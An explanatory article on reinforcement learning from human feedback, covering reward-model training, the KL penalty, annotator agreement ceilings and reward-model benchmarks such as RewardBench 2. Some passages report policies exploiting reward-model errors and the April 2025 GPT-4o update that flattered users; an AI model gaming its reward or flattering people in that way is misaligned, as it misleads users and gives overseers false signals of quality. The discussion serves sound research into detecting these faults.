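# Reward model quality, KL regularisation and overfitting to annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback

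## How human comparisons become a reward and then a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People pick the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a numerical score, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Researchers first used the method around 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarising text, and by 2022 were using it to turn general language models into assistants that follow instructions.

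Reward models are trained on comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, but people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is far easier than writing a good answer from scratch. The preferred answer in a comparison may still be wrong, since it only has to be judged better than the alternative.

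The score, usually called the proxy reward, is therefore a stand-in for actual quality, the true reward. How much the two differ depends on how well the reward model has learned people's choices, whose choices they were, and how far training may change the language model to raise its score.

### The three steps in InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI built from its GPT-3 language model and described in March 2022. The models are long obsolete, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains the whole pipeline and gives its numbers, which makes InstructGPT a good running example.

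OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, these annotators wrote model answers, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The result is a passable assistant. It is also the starting point for what comes later, and OpenAI kept a fixed copy of it: the reference policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.)

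The second step produces the reward model, which scores responses. For each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. OpenAI then took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and response. This reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because the smaller size saved computing power and training at the larger size could be unstable.

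The third step, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A developer can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses. Lambert reports that this "on-policy" data matters a good deal, because models write differently and a reward model is more reliable on the kind of text it was trained on. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, though, were of responses from the supervised models of the first step.

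Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the same GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### From choices to scores

To get from "A is better than B" to a number for each, the reward model needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that the log odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their rewards:

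$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Each response gets one score regardless of who is choosing, so the same scores have to fit both an annotator who prefers brevity and one who prefers detail.

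Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when a reward model gives both responses the same score, 0.31 when it scores the preferred response higher by 1, and 1.31 when it scores that response lower by 1. If annotators split 73 to 27 on the same comparison and the data record that split, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, so training does not push the gap towards infinity. But most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a label from only one contractor, so the data seldom showed directly where people would have disagreed.

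The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. A reward of 4 has no meaning on its own, and the comparisons give no reason to think that a poem with a reward of 4 is better than an answer to a tax question with a reward of 2. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, shifting the rewards so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0. The shift is harmless for reinforcement learning because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount.

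### The objective and the KL penalty

A policy that trained on the score alone would drift towards whatever the reward model rates highest, including text unlike anything the annotators compared. The usual brake is a charge for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, over responses drawn from the policy:

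$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. After some training, the policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The log ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.59 for A and −1.61 for B. The KL divergence is the average of these, weighted by the new probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the policy always gave A, the divergence would be 0.69 nats. If A had been a one-in-a-million response under the reference policy, always giving it would produce a divergence of 13.8 nats. The penalty is therefore heaviest for responses that the reference policy would almost never give.

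The full objective is the expected reward minus a coefficient, beta, times this divergence:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the two-response example, let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Moving from even odds to 90% A raises the expected reward by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. With beta at 0.1, the KL penalty for this move is about 0.04, well below the gain. With beta at 2, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so even odds would be better. The best policy for any given beta has an exact formula. Beta is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence, so its strength depends on the reward model's scale. If every score doubles, the same beta restrains the policy half as much.

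To limit over-optimisation of the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues applied the KL penalty in InstructGPT at each token, the word fragment that language models read and write. The log probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so the training code can subtract part of the penalty at each one, while the reward model scores the whole response once. The training objective for their final models also included a term that rewarded them for continuing to predict ordinary text well, because RLHF had made the models worse at some standard language tests.

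*RubricArmor* (2026) lists proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as common algorithms for pursuing such an objective. PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, makes a response more likely when its reward exceeds a second network's prediction, and it limits how much any single update can change the policy. GRPO doesn't use a prediction network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and, as *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes it, computes each answer's advantage relative to the group. PPO's limit on single updates does not replace the KL penalty, because many small updates can still move the policy far from where it began.

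### Three faults that need different tests

A reward model can fit its data poorly and rank ordinary pairs of responses differently from the annotators whose choices it learned from. This may happen because it was trained on too few comparisons or because it learned to rely on something like length. Developers can detect the problem before any reinforcement learning by holding out some comparisons and counting how often the reward model ranks the preferred response first.

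A policy can also exploit a reward model that passed that check. The held-back comparisons contain responses like those earlier models wrote, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards any response that scores highly, and some of the highest scores will be mistakes. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. The flaw in the reward can be small. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces part of the habit to a reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally favoured such metaphors. The problem did not show up as a sharp drop in any evaluation score.

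Another fault is collecting data from too few kinds of people. Even if the reward model fits its comparisons perfectly and the policy exploits no errors in it, the result suits only the people who supplied the choices. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. Their annotators were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and judged responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers. The instructions also affected the model's behaviour. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and the researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. Neither more comparisons from the same 40 people nor a stronger KL penalty would fix these problems. Even detecting them requires judgements from other people, and OpenAI made a first attempt at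 this with annotators who had supplied no training data.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it said "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*). The clicks came from a far wider public than 40 contractors. They seem to have recorded reasonably well what pleased people in the moment, but pleasing the user was only part of what OpenAI wanted the reward to represent.

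### What supplies the reward in 2026

By 2025 there were alternatives to the reward model that outputs a single number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement, and from implicit reward models, where the policy trains directly on the preference pairs without a separate scorer. The preferences may also come from an AI system instead of a person.

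For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the learned reward with a verifiable one, which comes from a check such as a match with the known answer or a passing test. They can still use the KL penalty. For example, *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests. The reward is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 otherwise, and the objective is the same expected reward minus beta times the divergence from the supervised model.

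Open-ended tasks have no such check, and for them the main alternative to a learned score is a rubric. In *RubricArmor*, a rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. A language model marks each criterion pass or fail, and the reward is the share that pass. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that a single number is hard to interpret and misses the many aspects of a good response. However, rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the model that does the marking, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

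*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports using rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced conventional scalar reward models with a generative reward model that uses rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, so the same network learns both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek says that a minimal but diverse set of human annotations was enough. This removes the separate scorer, but a model's judgement still stands in for people's, and with fewer annotations, each one presumably has more influence.

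The leading American companies disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers, so human comparisons still feed into its work on models. The card says that training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Anthropic's published constitution, but it does not explain how those selections become a reward. In 2025 OpenAI described its methods as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning "with reward signals from a variety of sources" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but its section on training does not identify the grader. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, lists user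 interactions, synthetic data and material from vendors and experienced professionals, but does not specify whether any of it consists of comparisons. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

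## Training a reward model and measuring its accuracy against annotators

The basic test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons. This accuracy depends on the annotators and the choice of test set as well as on the model.

### Choosing comparisons and holding some back

The prompts should resemble those the policy will receive in use. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers of an earlier version, removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 per user. They also split the data by user, so that no user had prompts in both the training and test sets. One person often sends many versions of the same request. A random split would put some of these in each set, and the reward model could then do well on the test by memorising training examples.

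The choice of responses also affects the measured accuracy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, annotators compared summaries from several models and from the people who wrote the posts. When the researchers did some comparisons themselves, they agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with the human one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. A test set full of easy pairs therefore overstates the reward model's accuracy on the harder task that reinforcement learning requires, which is telling apart responses from a single policy.

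Most responses in a reward model's training data appear in very few comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with a public chatbot ranking, where 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 chatbots, enough to estimate a score for each one directly. A typical reward-model dataset has only half as many comparisons as responses, so the model has to learn which features of a text go with being preferred. This lets it score new responses, but it can also learn the wrong features.

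Sun and colleagues also question the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt, and their analysis supports comparisons across prompts. These would put the scores for different prompts on a common scale, but annotators would have to decide, for example, whether a poem is better than an answer to a tax question.

### Why shuffled rankings caused overfitting

InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at a time because this produced comparisons quickly. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit to the particular responses in it.

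The model overfit because it trained on the same responses repeatedly. When the pairs were shuffled, a response from a ranking of nine could contribute to eight separate updates of the model's weights. Ouyang and colleagues report that the model tends to overfit after one epoch, meaning one full pass through the data, and with shuffling, one epoch included several passes over each response. The pairs also weren't independent evidence, because if an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds no new judgement.

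The solution was to keep all the pairs from one ranking in the same batch. The model scored each of the nine responses once, and the training code averaged the loss over all 36 pairs, so the whole ranking contributed to a single update. Accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons improved greatly. Training also took less compute, because the model no longer had to reprocess a response for every pair it appeared in.

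Stiennon and colleagues had also trained for one epoch, which became the accepted practice. However, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, found that training for longer can help. The best number of epochs may depend on the test. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a public dataset of human comparisons. Two epochs gave better accuracy than three on held-out MultiPref comparisons, but three gave a better score on RewardBench 2. Most of that gain came on questions that test whether a response keeps to the prompt. The researchers suspect that the extra training taught the models this general skill but also made them overfit to other patterns in MultiPref.

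A developer can save the model after each epoch and use held-out data to choose between the copies. Results also vary with the random seed, which affects the initial weights and the order of the data, so Stiennon and colleagues trained three to ten copies of each reward model with different seeds and kept the best. The chosen copy's score is probably a little inflated by luck, so its accuracy needs to be measured again on comparisons that were not used to choose it.

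### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy treats a gap of 0.1 between two scores the same as a gap of 5. Calibration measures whether the gaps are the right size. For example, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that among held-out comparisons with a gap of about 1, roughly 73% of the labels should favour the higher-scoring response. If only 60% do, the reward model is overconfident. The usual test groups comparisons by predicted probability and compares each group's average prediction with the actual share of labels that favour the higher-scoring response.

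Overfitting can damage a reward model's calibration without changing its accuracy. When a comparison has only one label, the model can always reduce its training loss by widening the score gap between two responses it already ranks as the annotator did. Further epochs may then make the scores more extreme without changing the order of any responses. This shows up in the loss on held-out comparisons, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

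How much calibration matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly to pick out the best one. This is enough for best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also needs accurate gaps between scores, because exaggerated gaps weaken the penalty relative to the reward.

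RewardBench 2 includes a related check that uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread of scores among the correct answers. If "red" scored far above "green", reinforcement learning would push the policy towards always answering "red".

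### The ceiling that disagreement sets

InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted which of two responses an annotator preferred 72.4% of the time, when tested on the annotators whose labels they were trained on. Those annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When annotators disagree about a comparison, no model can match all their labels, so accuracy well below 100% does not necessarily mean that a reward model is poor.

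The best possible accuracy can be worked out from the agreement rate, up to a range. For a given comparison, let $q$ be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular response, so that $q$ lies between 0.5 and 1. A perfect reward model picks the popular response every time and matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability $q$. Two annotators who label independently agree if both pick the popular response or both pick the other one, which has probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Writing $d = 2q - 1$ for the margin between the two responses gives

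$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + d}{2}, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1 + d^2}{2}$$

Average agreement of 72.6% means that the average of $d^2$ over all comparisons is 0.452. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, so the average of $d$ is at least 0.452. The average of $d$ also cannot exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$, which is 0.672. Therefore

$$\frac{1 + 0.452}{2} = 72.6\% \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + 0.672}{2} = 83.6\%$$

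At the lower end, annotators are unanimous on 45.2% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. A perfect model predicts all of the first group correctly and half of the second. At the upper end, annotators split 83.6 to 16.4 on every comparison.

A reward model at 72.4% could thus be almost perfect or 11 points short of the best possible, and we cannot tell which from the agreement rate alone. Collecting several labels per comparison can help distinguish these cases. In the summarisation project, single labels agreed with the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels agreed 77% of the time. If people were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on all the others, taking a majority would not have raised agreement, because the majority of three random choices is still random. If every comparison had the same split, taking a majority would have raised agreement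 to about 78%.

The actual figure is close to the second prediction, which suggests an accuracy ceiling near 83% for that data. This estimate assumes that the researchers chose much as the annotators did, and it uses only the comparisons with enough labels. If annotators disagreed about InstructGPT's responses in a similar way, its reward model's accuracy could still have risen by around ten percentage points.

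The ceiling on accuracy applies to matching one person's label. A perfect model could score close to 100% against the majority view of a large group. Accuracy figures are therefore only comparable if the test labels were collected in the same way. For example, Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only labels that annotators had given with high confidence, which should raise the ceiling.

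### More data, larger models and better-chosen data

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. At that rate, gaining five points from data alone would take about 23 times as many comparisons. Accuracy has a ceiling, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

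These comparisons all came from annotators whom OpenAI had trained and monitored. Public preference data is much less reliable, and adding more of it may not improve a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a Skywork AI project, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them in two stages. It used these to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

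The first stage covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. Human annotators checked some of the labels under a strict protocol, and language models labelled others after being given similar human-checked examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. They then searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the reward model had predicted incorrectly or with low confidence, and labelled these next.

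The second stage used no further human labour. If the reward model from the first stage assigned high confidence to a pair's existing label, the pair could stay as it was. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, provided another filter.

In tests on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model. By contrast, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the average score of the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, across six benchmarks.

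The gain came mainly from careful human work. In a separate test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on what the annotators were given. From a starting score of 71.0, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. A description of the task and guidance on what to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, which let annotators use search engines and language models to check facts and code, increased it to 3.2.

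Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of some discarded pairs and trained on those as well, which raised the best model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels should not have helped, so many of the original labels were probably wrong, in the sense that they disagreed with the human-checked labels and the models trained on those labels. A filter of this kind can also remove the choices of people who had good reasons to disagree.

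In the summarisation project, removing labels that annotators were unsure of made the reward model less accurate, and excluding annotators who often disagreed with the researchers did not help. A label that is right 65% of the time still carries some information, which filtering discards. Filtering seems to help when many labels are more likely to be wrong than right, as in some public data, and much less when the annotators are already competent.

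### Getting better labels from annotators

Before the main task, Stiennon and colleagues paid new annotators to train on a shared set of comparisons, sometimes showing them straight away which summary the researchers preferred and why. They kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the main task, 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could track agreement and discuss differences.

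Annotators can agree because they are all careful or because they all use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, so high agreement doesn't prove that their work is good. The InstructGPT annotators who supplied no training data had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group.

Another common check is to include golden questions, whose answers the developer already knows. They work best when annotators cannot distinguish them from ordinary questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of golden question with 90 paid participants, who each answered two golden questions and seven ordinary ones. For half of the participants, the golden questions looked like the rest. Those who got both right were 92.2% accurate on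 the ordinary questions, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. For the other half, the golden questions openly told participants which response to select, and the gap was smaller (90.3% compared with 83.3%).

The researchers chose the disguised questions from the comparisons on which an existing reward model was most confident. On most of six datasets, the model matched over 90% of the labels for the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest. Finding candidates this way takes little effort, but people should check them, since the model can be confident and wrong. The ordinary questions in the experiment also had fairly clear answers, so the results are weak evidence about who judges close calls well.

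Having several people label the same comparison gives a more reliable answer but uses money that could buy new comparisons. The summarisation project usually collected one label per comparison. Collecting three on the same budget would have left it with a third as many comparisons. At 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling of the data, that would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points, before any gain from better labels. Repeated labels are easier to justify for a test set, which is smaller and is needed to measure how much people disagree.

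The level of agreement between annotators carries information about the strength of a preference. Kaufmann and colleagues developed a method that trains the reward model to put a larger gap between two responses' scores when there is evidence of a stronger preference. The MultiPref dataset has four labels for each comparison, and using the agreement between them raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over standard Bradley-Terry training. The method matched the standard result with about 30% fewer comparisons, though a developer would have to pay for several labels on each one. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could have been chance. Using their response times did not help, perhaps because they were also answering other questions.

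### Telling careless labels from real disagreement

An annotator who often disagrees with an expert may be careless or may simply have different preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model carelessness as random guessing. An annotator considers a comparison properly with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. The chance of agreeing with an expert is then

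$$P(\text{agree with expert}) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is close to 1 if careful annotators and the expert have strong preferences for the same responses, and close to 0 if most comparisons are close calls. If $\bar{c}$ is 0.2, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 60% of the time, and one who guesses on half the comparisons agrees 55% of the time. On three of the four datasets the researchers examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to tell two such annotators apart.

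Their alternative is to give the same person the same comparison twice. If a careful annotator still guesses with probability $\delta$, the chance of giving the same answer both times is

$$P(\text{same answer twice}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

With $\delta$ at 0.1, the careful annotator repeats their choice 95% of the time, and the one who guesses on half the comparisons repeats theirs 72.5% of the time. This difference is much easier to detect, and it does not depend on whether the annotator shares the expert's taste. Two annotators who are each consistent but disagree with each other probably have a real difference of opinion. The test misses careless annotators who follow a consistent habit, such as always picking the longer response. It also fails if annotators remember their first answer, so the repeats should be far apart.

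The researchers on the summarisation project agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Some of their earlier disagreement probably arose because one of them had missed a detail, although people also defer to colleagues.

### Testing for superficial cues

A reward model can reach good accuracy partly by relying on features that usually accompany good answers, such as length or confident wording. The most direct test changes one feature and keeps everything else as similar as possible. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators improve summaries with very small edits. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the figures fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. People sometimes prefer longer summaries for good reasons, so the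 evidence of bias is that the model favoured length more than they did.

The same project swapped people's roles in summaries, so that actions were attributed to the wrong person. The larger reward model scored the original summary higher 97.2% of the time, so its scores did not depend on length and fluency alone.

For formatting and elaborate style, a benchmark called RM-Bench pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. In the easy condition the correct answer also has the more elaborate style, in the normal condition the styles match, and in the hard condition the incorrect answer is the more elaborate one. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. Liu and colleagues at Skywork report these accuracies, in percent:

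| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (2024) | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The older Skywork model did worse than chance in the hard condition, so style often outweighed correctness. The newer models did much better, but style still affected them. The two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same preference data, so the large difference between them must come mostly from the language models they were built on.

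A developer who does not know which cues to look for can search for them statistically. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to mark 19 features, such as helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment, in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons, then estimated how much each feature added to a reward model's score when the others stayed the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81. These estimates show which features are associated with high scores, but not whether the features cause the high scores.

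To test for a causal effect, the researchers had a language model rewrite a sample of the responses in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Positive sentiment was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the preferred response less positive, the odds of the model switching to the wrong response rose by about 13%. The reward model was small, at 435 million parameters, and larger ones may be more robust.

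The reward model ranked 26% of the pairs against the human choice. Often the two responses in these pairs differed little, or GPT-4 also disagreed with the annotator, so some of the disagreements were not the reward model's errors. A developer should therefore have people judge some of the disputed pairs again before concluding that the model relies on a superficial cue.

A developer can test for flattery in the same way, by adding a compliment to an otherwise unchanged answer, or making the answer agree with a mistake in the user's question, and seeing whether the score goes up. People should judge the same pairs of answers, because if annotators like flattery too, the reward model can match their choices perfectly and still reward the policy for flattering users.

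## Choosing a reward model: benchmarks and what they miss

Many developers download a reward model instead of training one, and those who train their own usually have several to choose from. Public benchmarks rank reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of prompts and responses. This accuracy predicts performance in best-of-n sampling fairly well, but it is less reliable for predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

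### How RewardBench 2 works

RewardBench 2, a benchmark from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
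| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a harmful request that the other three fulfil |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, while the others answer a slightly different one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers |

The benchmark counts a response as correct if it passed a check. For factuality, GPT-4o labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to pick the same correct response from the four. The two models disagreed on about 30% of the prompts, which the researchers dropped. For instruction following, a program checked the constraint, and all four responses came from the same language model so that they would be about equally well written. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure agreement with annotators. If annotators favoured confident mistakes, a reward model that had learned their choices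 perfectly would score badly.

About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that people put to chatbots. The researchers made sure no prompt appeared in 20 common tests of language models. If a benchmark shares prompts with those tests, it can seem to predict a policy's results on them just because of the overlap.

A reward model gets a point when it scores the correct response above the other three, so random guessing scores 25%. This is harder than choosing between two responses. A reward model that beat each incorrect response 90% of the time, independently, would beat all three only 73% of the time. Leading models score about 20 percentage points lower here than on the original RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of response pairs.

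The Ties domain tests whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a model scores "red", "green" and "blue" at 4.0, 3.5 and 3.2 as colours of the rainbow, and "brown" at 1.0. It passes both tests, because the gap is 2.2 and the spread is 0.8. If "brown" scored 2.9, the order would still be right, but the gap would be only 0.3 and the model would fail the second test.

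The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. Scores on the small domains are also noisy. With 160 prompts, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and a difference of a point or two in the overall average is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Leading models and other benchmarks

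In the results that Malik and colleagues published, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the model trained on 26 million filtered preference pairs, scored highest at 84.1. A 72-billion-parameter judge from Contextual AI followed with 82.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, scored 79.5. The Skywork model had a nearly perfect score of 98.4 in the Focus domain but only 66.3 on precise instruction following, where most of the others scored below 55.

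General language models have improved since then. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on a pairwise version of the benchmark, which split each set of four responses into three pairs and left out the Ties domain. GPT-5 scored 93.4 without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.1 with it, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.0. The pairwise task is easier, so these scores cannot be compared with Skywork's 84.1. Developers still use the Skywork family. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, takes its reward from the version built on Qwen3 8B.

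RM-Bench, which has easy, normal and hard style conditions, reuses the prompts of the original RewardBench. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts: people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and right and wrong answers to five existing tests, including MATH and MMLU. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists more specialised benchmarks, including Long-form RewardBench for long documents and RewardMATH for mathematics. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow an individual user's criteria.

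The general benchmarks rank reward models fairly similarly. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.96 with RM-Bench, 0.95 with the correctness part of PPE and 0.89 with the part of PPE based on human votes. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the 17 include three deliberately bad models that do poorly on everything.

### Best-of-16 and PPO give different winners

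The same researchers tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in use. For best-of-n, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, write 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it rated highest. The average score of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the answers because a stronger one would get most of the 16 right, so the reward model's choice would matter little. The correlation may be lower for today's better policies.

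They then trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO and a beta of 0.05. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. A related model trained directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with Tulu preference data | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
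| Three built on Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with Skywork preference data only | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

RewardBench 2 identified the reward models with reversed labels. But among the nine models in the first row, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark had no clear effect on results after PPO. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only about 55.5.

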